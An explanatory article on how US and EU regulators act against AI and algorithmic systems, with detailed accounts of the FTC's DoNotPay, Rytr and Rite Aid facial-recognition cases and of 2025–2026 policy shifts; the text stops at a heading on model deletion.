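# Enforcement actions against AI and algorithmic systems: which harms regulators act on

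## Who can act against an algorithmic system, and what becomes public

An enforcement action is a formal step that a public authority takes against a named party: a complaint, a lawsuit, an order, a fine or a settlement. For about a decade, authorities in the United States and Europe have taken such actions against companies over algorithmic systems, meaning software that scores, ranks, recognises or talks to people, most of which is now called artificial intelligence (AI). The systems have included a pharmacy chain's face-recognition cameras and a tutoring firm's hiring software. Lawyers and policy people loosely call the publicly known actions "the record", and many of them read it for clues about which AI harms governments will police.

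The public record of enforcement actions omits some harms, mostly for legal reasons. A case appears only if someone complained or noticed the harm, an agency had power over the company, the harm fell under a statute that the agency enforces, and the matter was not settled privately. Guidance documents and open letters, which warn an industry without accusing anyone, are not enforcement actions, although news stories often conflate them.

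### Five enforcers and the laws they use

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, does most of its AI work under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC (2025) defines deception as a material claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. The agency need not prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. Unfairness is harder to show. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC can act before the injury happens, at least in principle.

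The FTC cannot act against banks, federal credit unions, common carriers such as phone companies, or most nonprofits. The president can also now remove FTC commissioners at will, because in June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned a 90-year-old precedent that had let Congress protect members of independent commissions from dismissal (CBS News, *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*). As a result, the agency's priorities will probably change more sharply from one administration to the next.

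The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) handles consumer finance and can act against large banks. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending. The act and the CFPB's Regulation B also require lenders to tell rejected applicants why, giving reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) applied that duty to lenders that use AI. A separate statute bans unfair, deceptive or abusive practices in consumer finance. "Abusive" roughly covers taking advantage of customers' confusion or their reliance on the company.

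The CFPB has withdrawn much of its guidance on these powers, including the 2023 circular, which is now on its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The law firm Krieg DeVault also lists a 2022 circular on credit decisions by complex algorithms among the withdrawals. *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, from the trade body America's Credit Unions, adds the policy statement on abusive practices. Withdrawing guidance does not repeal regulations, so the duty to give reasons under Regulation B still applies.

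Discrimination law changed more fundamentally in 2026. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or age. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice falls harder on a protected group without sufficient justification. Most complaints about biased algorithms concern disparate impact, because nobody explicitly programmed the systems to reject a protected group. The CFPB's new rule, in force since July 21, 2026, removes disparate impact from federal credit law. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (Husch Blackwell, 2026) reports that the Bureau adopted the rule despite some 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. In August the FTC also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts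 association of community developers sued over the CFPB rule on October 29, 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), which comes from a group that represents them.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the federal laws against workplace discrimination by race, sex, age, disability and other traits. It relies on charges, which are formal complaints that individual workers or applicants file, in most states within 300 days. An applicant whom software screens out gets the same form email as other rejected applicants and has no particular reason to suspect discrimination, so they may never file a charge. The statutes cover employers, employment agencies and unions, which makes the vendor of a screening tool harder to pursue. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic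 Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) analyses 15 cases, including *Mobley v. Workday*, a private suit that tests whether the statutes reach such vendors. The EEOC cannot impose fines. If a private employer will not settle, the agency has to sue, and under the main statutes federal law caps compensatory and punitive damages at $300,000 per worker, even for the largest firms.

State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, are the least constrained enforcers in the United States. *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* (Frankel, Chandler and colleagues, 2026) lists consumer protection, civil rights, privacy and biometric statutes among their tools, along with a general authority to sue on behalf of residents. Most states let them seek penalties for a first violation. They can compel documents and testimony and act jointly with other states, and because most are elected,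 they have a strong incentive to do so publicly. Frankel and colleagues call them the primary AI enforcers. The paper comes from a law firm that sells investigations work, but the federal retreat makes the claim believable. Each attorney general can act only for one state's residents, however, and Congress could override state AI laws.

In the European Union, national data protection authorities act against algorithmic systems by enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, even for a first offence. They cannot act against an AI system that does harm without processing personal data.

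Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. It investigates and circulates a draft decision. Authorities elsewhere then have four weeks to object, and if they cannot agree, a board of all the authorities settles the dispute. In an emergency, any authority can impose a temporary measure in its own country for up to three months. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, so every national authority can pursue it separately. One authority's fine on an AI company has already been overturned because of the one-stop-shop rule.

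### Laws that do not mention AI

Almost none of these statutes mentions AI, because legislators wrote most of them long before it mattered. The GDPR comes closest, with a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. A few laws do name AI, including the EU's AI Act and New York City's rule on auditing hiring tools, but some are short-lived. Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, the best-known American example, was no longer law by July 2026, when *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) described the federal campaign against such laws.

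No federal statute forbids a bad automated decision as such, so a complaint about AI has to be brought under some other law. Suppose a nonbank online lender advertises a model "free of human bias". The model reads applicants' phone contacts and turns down a 61-year-old nurse with an excellent credit history. Her letter gives the reason as "insufficient profile". She objects that a machine judged her badly and nobody will explain why. If the lender had no evidence for "free of human bias", the FTC has a deception case. The letter probably violates Regulation B. The use of phone contacts might interest a state attorney general, or a data protection authority if she lived in France. She suspects age discrimination, but that is now the hardest claim for a federal agency to bring, because the agency would need signs of intent.

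The charge a regulator brings can differ considerably from the harm that prompted it. In 2024 the FTC acted against NGL Labs, which ran an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers. The concern was bullying, but in a January 2025 list of its AI work, the FTC describes the charge as false claims that the company's AI moderation filtered out bullying. The FTC would have had a harder case against a rival app that made no such claims.

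In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws risk deceiving their customers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The proposal turns a disagreement about state regulation into a theory of deception. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) criticized it, likening it to the agency's 1978 attempt to restrict sugary-food advertising to children, after which Congress cut back the agency's powers. The statement is still only a proposal, and no company has yet had to defend itself against it in court.

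### One complaint, stage by stage

The nurse reports the lender on the FTC's website. Her report goes into Consumer Sentinel, a database that receives several million reports a year and that the FTC and other federal, state and local agencies use to find cases. The public sees annual totals but not her report. Most matters end at this stage. The FTC does not resolve individual reports, so hers counts mainly if it resembles many others or if a journalist takes an interest.

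Advocacy groups can act more publicly by sending the agency a formal complaint and publishing it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center did this in 2019 over HireVue's AI assessments of job candidates, as did the American Civil Liberties Union in 2024 over Aon's employment tests; Chien and colleagues cite both. Outsiders can then read the accusation but often never learn what the agency concluded.

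In fiscal year 2024 the EEOC received 88,531 new charges, covering every kind of discrimination, and filed 111 lawsuits on the merits, or about one for every 800 charges. That ratio is a fair measure of how few charges become public cases brought by the agency. It overstates how many come to nothing, because some of the rest settled and others went on as private suits after the agency stepped aside. Federal law bars EEOC staff from disclosing a charge before a lawsuit.

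FTC investigations are generally non-public until the agency files a complaint. The FTC may confirm one earlier if the target has already disclosed it in a press release or public filing, or if the commissioners decide that disclosure is in the public interest. The agency made a rare exception of this kind in January 2025, when it announced that it had referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot, My AI, to the Justice Department. Staff seldom announce that they have closed an investigation. State attorneys general, by contrast, often issue a press release when they open one.

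Next the lender receives a civil investigative demand, an order to provide documents, testimony and written answers. It can petition the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand, but these petitions are public, so a company that wants to keep the investigation quiet has a good reason to comply. Outsiders usually learn of a demand from the company, a court dispute or a leak. The 2023 demand to OpenAI became known when the *Washington Post* published it.

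Negotiation follows, also in private, and this is the other stage at which many cases end. The lender may fix its letters and drop the slogan, and staff may decide that the remaining case is not worth the years it would take. If staff continue, the commissioners vote on whether there is "reason to believe" that the lender broke the law. A complaint naming the lender becomes public only after that vote.

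A consent order, which is a legally binding settlement, usually appears the same day. The company accepts conditions, typically without admitting liability, and gives up its right to judicial review. The FTC takes public comments for thirty days before making the order final. If a company contests the case instead, it goes before an administrative law judge, then on appeal to the full Commission, a federal appeals court and possibly the Supreme Court. Alternatively, the FTC sues directly in federal court for an injunction. These proceedings are largely public, but few companies choose them, so much of the record consists of allegations that no judge has tested.

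Even the public records are scattered. Chien and colleagues searched the two main legal databases and got 88 results, most of them irrelevant. They then had to use government websites and general search engines, because legal databases routinely miss agency proceedings and lower-court cases.

### What an order can require

The FTC's main weakness is that it generally cannot seek civil penalties for a first violation of the FTC Act, as the law firm Hunton explains in *FTC Issues Notice of Penalty Offenses to Over 700 Retailers*. It can seek them if the company breaks an existing order or a specific FTC rule. Otherwise, it must first have warned the company through a notice of penalty offenses, which lists practices the Commission has already condemned in litigated decisions. According to the FTC, consent orders do not count towards that list. Most AI cases end in consent orders, so one company's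 settlement does not expose others to fines for the same conduct. The FTC has issued notices on unsupported product claims and money-making schemes, which could apply to some AI marketing. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* in the eCFR, the US government's online rulebook.

For years the FTC sought refunds by going straight to federal court and asking judges to order repayment, and it won $1.27 billion this way in a case against the payday lender Scott Tucker. The Supreme Court unanimously ended the practice in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). Unless the company broke a specific rule, the FTC must now finish its administrative process first, then go to court and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Companies can still agree to pay in a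 settlement, but they negotiate knowing that refunds are now harder for the FTC to win in court.

Legal caps can make even the maximum penalty trivial. In 2022, Meta settled Justice Department claims that its algorithms steered housing ads by race and sex. The civil penalty was $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed.

The other remedies govern conduct, and they may well hurt a large company more. Some are outright bans. The FTC barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition and NGL Labs from offering anonymous messaging to under-18s. More often, an order lets the company continue under conditions, such as having evidence for claims about an AI product's accuracy or bias, or keeping less data. FTC administrative orders normally last twenty years, and breaking one brings fines that the first offence did not.

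The remedy most specific to AI is model deletion, an order to destroy algorithms or models that a company built with data it obtained or used unlawfully. The FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo-storage app, required the company to delete the face-recognition models it had developed from users' pictures. The European Data Protection Board concluded in December 2024 that its member authorities may, depending on the facts, order the erasure of a model trained on unlawfully processed personal data. The remedy most affects companies that trained their own models on their users' data. A company that rents a model from a larger supplier may have little to delete beyond its settings and prompts.

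## False claims about AI products: the FTC from DoNotPay to Rytr

On September 25, 2024, the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Lina Khan, who then chaired the agency, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". Three of the companies, Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine, sold online storefronts that would supposedly earn buyers a large income, with AI as part of the sales pitch. FTC staff called such schemes "oldies but not-so-goodies", according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. The other two companies were DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", and Rytr, whose writing tool could produce customer reviews. The commissioners approved the Rytr case three to two and the other four unanimously. Fifteen months later the agency cancelled its order against Rytr.

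### The robot lawyer

DoNotPay charged most subscribers $36 every two months for a chatbot that the company claimed would let them sue anyone at the press of a button. The FTC's *Complaint* against the company reproduces many pages of this advertising. DoNotPay's website prominently quoted the *Los Angeles Times* as calling the robot lawyer "astonishingly similar" to human lawyers. The quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site where the newspaper publishes young people's writing.

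An assault victim who chose DoNotPay's "Sue Now" feature typed a short phrase describing the incident. The chatbot then invited further questions or concerns, but it answered all of them with the same irrelevant reply about account settings. The customer received a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning that a lawsuit could be costly. Another feature promised to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, but it did not do so.

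DoNotPay had never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. Its employees had not checked the quality of most of the documents, and it had hired no lawyers to check them. The FTC's main charge was that the "robot lawyer" claims were false or misleading, or "not substantiated at the time the representations were made".

The second half of that charge is the substantiation test, which is the main basis for cases about AI marketing. Under long-standing FTC doctrine, a company that makes a factual claim about a product also implies that it has a reasonable basis for the claim. If it has none, the advertisement is deceptive, even if the product later turns out to work. A test run after the advertisement appears does not meet this requirement.

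This is convenient for a regulator dealing with an AI product. The FTC needed only DoNotPay's advertisements, which were public, and the company's records, which it could demand. The evidence was that DoNotPay had no tests to support its claims. The agency did not have to examine a model, explain its outputs or settle how good a lawyer has to be. A technical inspection would have led to another company's system anyway, because part of DoNotPay's service ran on OpenAI's ChatGPT.

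The FTC's *Decision and Order* of January 2025 applies the same test for the next twenty years. DoNotPay may not claim that its service performs like a lawyer, or like any other professional, unless it has reliable evidence when it makes the claim. The evidence must be tests or studies by qualified people, using methods the profession accepts. The company must also keep any evidence that contradicts a claim, including customer complaints, for five years after the claim stops running. It had to pay $193,000 and email people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the settlement. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

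An enforceable order against DoNotPay probably mattered more than the money. In January 2022, while the State Bar of California was investigating the company for practising law without a licence, its chief executive promised the Bar to stop using the phrase "world's first robot lawyer", but the phrase was still in the app stores in November 2023.

The order does not require DoNotPay to improve its chatbot, however. The Electronic Privacy Information Center asked the FTC to require disclaimers and an explanation of how the system works, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for audits before and after release. The FTC (2025) rejected both requests because the company would already need evidence for its claims. DoNotPay can therefore keep selling an untested legal chatbot if it advertises only what it can support with evidence. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who now chairs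 the agency, accepted this outcome. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) wrote that the case held AI companies to the same honesty standards as every other industry and did not regulate "AI qua AI". He doubted that the public would benefit from action against a company that honestly advertised its product as less capable than a lawyer.

### Large judgments, smaller payments

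The later cases follow the same pattern, though the false claims vary. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), a law firm's review, describes several. Workado, for example, sold a detector that was supposed to tell AI-written text from human writing. It said it had developed the tool on a broad range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, and that this made it more accurate for ordinary users. According to the FTC, the model had been trained mainly to classify academic writing. This case did depend on a fact about the model, but the company was in a position to know that fact and should have checked it before advertising.

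Cox Media and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, sold advertisers a service called "Active Listening". They said it used AI to target advertisements based on conversations that smart devices had overheard with people's consent. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that the firms were reselling email lists bought from data brokers at a large markup. The agency therefore charged them with deceiving the advertisers who paid for the service, rather than with eavesdropping on consumers.

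Air AI told entrepreneurs and small businesses that they were likely to earn substantial income from its conversational AI, and misrepresented its refund guarantees. FBA Machine, one of the storefront schemes from 2024, falsely guaranteed income from stores run with "AI-powered" software.

The judgment in a settlement can be more than the defendant pays. Air AI's proposed order carries an $18 million judgment, and DiResta does not report how much the defendants will pay. FBA Machine's $15.7 million judgment nearly matches the $15.9 million that the FTC said customers had lost, but the settlement suspends part of it because the defendants cannot pay. In such settlements the FTC normally relies on the defendants' sworn financial statements, and the full sum falls due if they lied. The Active Listening firms agreed to actual payments totaling $930,000, a much smaller sum, with $880,000 from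 Cox Media and $25,000 from each of the other two.

The gap between $18 million and DoNotPay's $193,000 probably comes from which rules applied and has little to do with how bad the AI was. The FTC has a specific rule on selling business opportunities, and since the *AMG* decision, showing that a company broke a rule has been its most direct way to get refunds in court. The business opportunity rule mostly doesn't cover companies that sell useless chatbots by subscription.

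Counts of these cases depend on what qualifies as an AI case. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, says that the FTC began more than a dozen cases over exaggerated or invented AI capabilities in 2025 alone. Adding the five cases from the sweep, minus one that the agency had filed in June 2024, gives a total of at least 17 since that September, not counting 2026. However, Fleischaker does not list the cases and writes for a law firm that advises companies on this risk. The total also includes schemes that used AI as little more than a marketing term. Without those, the number of cases about how well an AI product works is considerably smaller.

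Fleischaker also notes that many of the recent cases involve claims made to other businesses. In nearly all of them, the victim is the buyer, who spent money on a product that did not work as promised. Few of the cases concern people affected by a system they did not buy. Two exceptions are the shoppers in the FTC's 2023 case over Rite Aid's facial recognition and the consumers in the Rytr case.

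### Rytr and the tool that others may misuse

Rytr sold a general writing assistant with 43 "use cases", among them emails, blog posts and story plots. Unlimited text cost $29 a month. In April 2021 the company added a use case called "Testimonial & Review", in which the user chose a tone, typed a few words and received a finished review. In one example from the FTC's *Complaint* against Rytr, a user typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo". The tool produced an enthusiastic first-person account of a dog that smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat, none of which the user had mentioned.

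Twenty-four subscribers each used Rytr to generate more than 10,000 reviews. One produced over 39,200 in December 2022 for "replica" designer handbags and watches, and another produced more than 83,000 for moving companies.

The FTC brought two charges against Rytr. One relied on the "means and instrumentalities" doctrine, under which a company that gives others the means to deceive the public breaks the law itself. The other alleged unfairness, because a flood of fake reviews would mislead shoppers, who could not tell them from real ones, and take sales from honest competitors. Both charges depended on the FTC's assertion that the review tool had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering any service dedicated to, or marketed for, generating reviews, but it could keep its other writing tools.

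Ferguson (2024) dissented on legal grounds. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* traces the doctrine to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that falsely labelled its garments as wool, which retailers knew but shoppers did not. Since then, he argues, the FTC had mostly used the doctrine against products with no honest use, such as punchboards made for illegal lotteries, and against suppliers who passed false sales material to sellers. Rytr had made no false statement, and a customer could use its tool to draft an honest review. If a possible misuse were enough, he wrote, the makers of pencils, word processors and billboards would be liable too. He compared the tool to the Betamax video recorder, whose sale the Supreme Court refused to treat as copyright infringement because the recorder had substantial lawful uses.

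On his reading, a seller of such tools is still liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use its product to deceive. He also said he might have supported the complaint if the tool really had no legitimate use.

Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, concentrated on the evidence, noting that the FTC had not alleged that anyone posted a review from Rytr. The tool offered up to three drafts to compare, which she thought would be odd if users were meant to post them unread. She argued that a draft could even improve an honest review, since the dog's owner might read about reduced shedding, remember that the shedding had got worse, and say so. Holyoak also objected to the FTC using settlements to advance theories that a court would probably reject, because other companies read the settlements and change their behaviour anyway. SIIA, a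 software industry association, quoted her point that the FTC had alleged no posted reviews in *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024).

Consumer Reports (2024), a nonprofit that tests products, made the fullest case for liability. It argued that the FTC has long required companies to guard against foreseeable misuse by others. In nearly a hundred data-security cases since 2005, the agency has faulted companies for leaving customers' information open to attackers. It also won in court against Qchex, which let people create checks on any bank account number without adequately confirming that the account was theirs. Consumer Reports denied that this makes a company responsible for everything its customers do. The unfairness test weighs costs against benefits, so a company fails it only by neglecting measures that would cost less than the harm they would prevent. A company has to do more if its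 product's design makes misuse likely.

This argument is stronger than the dissents allow, and their pencil comparison is their weakest point. A pencil maker never finds out what its customers write, but Rytr's own records showed that one account produced 39,200 reviews of replica goods in a month. It is hard to think of an honest reason for that. Under Ferguson's own standard, those records might have given Rytr reason to know.

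But the FTC alleged the volumes without alleging that Rytr had noticed them or knew where the text went. It relied instead on the claim that the tool had almost no honest use, which the dog-shampoo example alone makes doubtful. Qchex is also a stronger precedent when a company's customers have demonstrably committed fraud. FTC staff had the names of the garage-door firms that one subscriber had "reviewed" in Grand Rapids, Tucson and elsewhere. Matching one of those reviews to a post on a public review site would have answered Holyoak's main objection, but the complaint cites no such match.

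The remedy was also rather blunt. The FTC received eight public comments, four on each side. The Consumer Federation of America and two allied groups supported the order but wanted Rytr to block prompts clearly meant for bulk generation as well. That limit alone would have stopped the garage-door reviews with little effect on people reviewing their own dog shampoo. The FTC (2024) kept the ban unchanged. It told critics that the case was narrow and did not mean that every company offering to generate reviews was breaking the law. The order became final in December 2024, again by three votes to two.

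### The AI Action Plan and the reversal

In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review its existing orders and, where appropriate, change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also told the agency to review investigations begun under the previous administration to ensure they did not advance legal theories with the same effect.

On December 22, 2025, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr with the company's consent. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first action under the plan. The vote was 2–0, with Ferguson now chairman and Mark Meador the only other commissioner.

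The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* closely follows the reasoning of the two dissents. The FTC found that Rytr had supplied no deceptive marketing material, that its tool was not inherently deceptive, and that the complaint had not alleged that Rytr knew or should have known of any unlawful use. The unfairness charge failed because the complaint had not shown likely injury or properly weighed the tool's benefits. The agency concluded that an order that corrected no violation could only burden innovation. In the *CFA Statement on the FTC's Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025), Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America called the decision "a green light for scammers."

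That probably overstates it, since posting fake reviews is still illegal and the FTC has had a specific rule against them since 2024. But the reversal matters for companies that make general-purpose tools, because the current FTC is unlikely to act against one without evidence of actual misuse that the company knew or should have known about. No court has ruled on either version of the theory. Holyoak had complained that the FTC was making law through settlements, and the FTC reversed its position in much the same way, by agreement with the only company involved.

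The doctrine survives in its older form. Fleischaker reports that in several recent cases the FTC has charged vendors that supplied deceptive sales material to other firms, a use of the doctrine that Ferguson's dissent had treated as proper. The plan also hasn't protected companies that make false claims about their AI. The order clearing Rytr cites DoNotPay as an example of accountability that the agency means to continue. The plan's effect on investigations is much harder to judge, because outsiders can see one cancelled order but not how many inquiries ended quietly.

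### Steering as deception

After narrowing one theory, the FTC proposed a broad new one in its July 2026 draft policy statement on steered outputs. According to the draft, companies sell their models as tools that give the best answer they can, so customers expect answers that are meant to be true. A company that steers its model towards some other objective without saying so may therefore be deceiving them. DiResta explains that a wrong answer does not in itself break the law, but misstating how often the model goes wrong can, and so can a design choice that puts another goal ahead of what users reasonably expect. A company can protect itself by disclosing the choice prominently enough to change what customers expect, but a line in the terms of service is not enough.

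The draft was still not final when DiResta wrote in August 2026. Techdirt has called it overreach, and Ferguson's own dissent in Rytr gives critics another objection. He wrote that the FTC "should not bend the law to get at AI", and warned that regulating a tool that helps people write raises free-speech problems. Defenders can reply that undisclosed steering is ordinary deception, because the company has let customers believe something untrue about what they are buying. That argument is fair where a company has advertised neutrality, but it is a stretch where the FTC has to infer the promise from how companies generally talk about AI.

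The proposal also gives up the main practical advantage of the DoNotPay approach, which is that the FTC needs only the advertisement and the company's files to show that the company lacked evidence for a claim. Under the proposal, the agency would have to show that a company steered its model away from accuracy, which means establishing what the accurate answer was and why the model gave a different one. The reason could be hard to establish because developers constantly change their models' behaviour for safety, for legal reasons and to make them more pleasant to use, and a single round of training may serve all of these purposes.

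## Rite Aid's facial recognition

On December 19, 2023, the FTC sued the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in a Pennsylvania federal court over face-recognition cameras that had led staff to treat innocent shoppers as thieves, and it announced a settlement the same day. This is the clearest federal case over how an AI system behaved rather than what its seller said about it. Because the charge was unfairness, the agency had to describe what the system did to people. It could do this without examining the software because Rite Aid's own logs recorded the same person in New York and California stores within 24 hours.

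Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations about facial recognition. Most of what is publicly known about the system comes from the FTC's complaint, and no judge has ruled on whether its allegations are true.

### From the watchlist to the shop floor

FTC (2023) alleged that Rite Aid and two vendors built a database of "persons of interest", mainly people the company believed had committed or attempted crimes in its stores. Each entry, called an enrollment, held a photograph and, where known, a name, a year of birth and a note of the alleged behaviour. The pictures came mostly from security cameras and employees' phones, and staff sometimes photographed a driver's licence or a video monitor. Rite Aid told store security to "push for as many enrollments as possible". The database grew to include at least tens of thousands of people, and the company generally kept their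 pictures indefinitely.

Store cameras captured the faces of everyone who came in. The software compared each face with the database and produced a confidence score for how likely it was that two pictures showed the same person. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, employees received an alert on their phones. The alert showed both pictures and an instruction but generally not the score, so staff could not tell a strong match from a marginal one. Most enrollments carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

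Employees were supposed to act only if they believed the match was correct. The instruction to "identify" a customer meant calling out the enrolled person's name, but by July 2020 most enrollments had no name attached. Staff recorded asking people to leave thousands of times because of enrollments without names. When an alert told them only to observe a customer or provide service, they recorded asking the customer to leave more often than they recorded observing.

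Employees acting on false matches followed shoppers, searched them, accused them of theft in front of their children or coworkers, and sent them away without their medicine. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, whose mother missed work because the girl was so distressed. Employees at another store called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her to a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

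### How often the system was wrong, and about whom

Rite Aid did not track its false matches, so the FTC had to work them out from an incomplete log. Between December 2019 and July 2020, staff recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts but marked thousands of others as wrong. Much of the remaining evidence was geographic. More than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the store that had enrolled the person. One person's enrollment set off more than 900 alerts in five days, across more than 130 stores.

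A picture that staff in the Bronx uploaded in May 2020 produced over 1,000 alerts by July, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. These were nearly 5% of all the system's alerts in that period, which implies a total of more than 20,000 in roughly ten weeks. The FTC never gave an overall error rate, and probably could not have, because nobody knows how many of the alerts with no recorded outcome were correct.

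There is indirect evidence that errors fell more heavily on some groups. About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in areas where they were not. Black, Asian and Latino shoppers were therefore more likely to be scanned. To assess accuracy, the FTC relied on the alerts' confidence scores, since low-scoring alerts were more likely to be wrong. Low scores were significantly more likely in stores in plurality-Black and plurality-Asian areas, and for enrolled people with typically feminine names.

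This analysis uses a store's neighbourhood as a proxy for the shopper's race and a low score as a proxy for a mistaken match. In its press release, the FTC went a little further and described the technology as more likely to generate false positives in Black and Asian communities. That is a reasonable inference, but the analysis did not measure it directly. The claim about Latino shoppers seems to rest on where the cameras were. Rite Aid was in the best position to produce better figures but, according to the FTC, never checked whether accuracy varied by race or gender.

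### The unfairness test applied

The FTC charged Rite Aid with using face recognition "without taking reasonable steps" to address the risk of harm from false matches. The charge had to meet all three parts of the unfairness test, under which a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

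The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness says that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so a case based only on embarrassment might have failed. The FTC alleged humiliation together with searches, police calls and customers who left without their prescriptions. It also listed wrongful arrest as a risk. Wrongful arrests have followed police face matches, but the FTC did not allege that one had happened at Rite Aid.

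On avoidability, the FTC alleged that Rite Aid never told customers about the system and instructed employees not to reveal it. The company had told Reuters that it notified customers through signs and an online privacy policy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rite Aid Drops Facial Recognition Tech* says that reporters found no notice in more than a third of the camera-equipped stores they visited, so some stores may have had one. Signs would probably not have made the harm avoidable, because innocent shoppers cannot know that they resemble a blurry photograph taken across the country and can avoid the risk only by buying their medicine elsewhere.

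The FTC addressed benefits in a single sentence, which asserts that they did not outweigh the harm. Rite Aid said the cameras deterred thieves and protected staff from violent crime. The FTC's best reply is that it objected to running the system without safeguards, not to face recognition itself. On that view, the harm has to be weighed against whatever Rite Aid saved by skipping the safeguards, which cannot have been much, and a tested system would presumably have caught thieves more reliably. Still, a court might well have questioned the agency hardest on this point. When the FTC cancelled its Rytr order in 2025, one of its reasons was that it had not properly weighed the tool's benefits in the complaint.

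The case therefore depended on what "reasonable steps" would have been. Rite Aid did not ask either vendor for evidence of accuracy, although the first vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. It ran a pilot without measuring false matches. An internal presentation in favor of expansion listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

The company also ignored its own image standards, which called for even lighting, both ears visible and no glasses. An employee told a vendor that most images from the cameras were inadequate, partly because many of the crimes took place at night. An executive complained that one enrollment had caused "dozens of false alerts" on the day it was uploaded. The entry included an instruction for staff to contact the police.

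Training was supposed to take one to two hours, but Rite Aid rarely checked that anyone had completed it. The materials mostly covered how to use the website and app and said little or nothing about false matches. After launch, the company did no regular accuracy testing, and it left entries active after staff had repeatedly marked the resulting alerts as bad matches. The FTC did not need to know how the algorithm worked to identify these failures, and it never specified how accurate the system should have been.

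### The ban and its timing

The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years, in stores or online. According to the FTC, any other automated biometric surveillance system, current or future, would need a monitoring programme and solid proof of accuracy before launch. Rite Aid would have to notify people in writing when it enrolled them or acted against them, answer their complaints, and shut the system down if it had reason to believe that inaccuracy was contributing to a risk of harm. Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus* adds that the programme required an annual written risk assessment covering disproportionate effects by race, ethnicity, gender, sex, age and disability.

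Rite Aid was bankrupt by then, and the FTC's complaint sought an injunction without naming a sum of money. A second count, largely unrelated to facial recognition, alleged that Rite Aid had violated a 2010 data-security order by failing to vet the vendors that handled its customers' information.

Rite Aid used facial recognition from October 2012 to July 2020, according to *Rite Aid 'left its customers facing humiliation,' says FTC* (Meyer, 2023). Reuters published its investigation, *Rite Aid deployed facial recognition systems in hundreds of U.S. stores* (Dastin, 2020), on July 28, 2020. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid stopped using the system only after learning that coverage was imminent. The agency sued almost three years and five months after the article. The FTC says a judge entered the order on February 26, 2024, more than eleven years after Rite Aid first used the system.

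In a statement quoted in The Record's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition following abuses*, the company said it had stopped using the technology before the FTC began investigating it. It also called the system a "pilot program" in a limited number of stores. The system ran in only about 200 of roughly 2,000 stores, but it ran for nearly eight years, which is long for a pilot. The company is right about the timing, and it switched off the cameras because of the reporters' work rather than FTC action. The data-security count may explain part of the FTC's delay, as the agency was still demanding vendor contracts in December 2022.

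The order's safeguards were probably never tested in practice, because Rite Aid closed its last 89 stores in October 2025, more than three years before the ban would have ended (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*).

### Deleting the models

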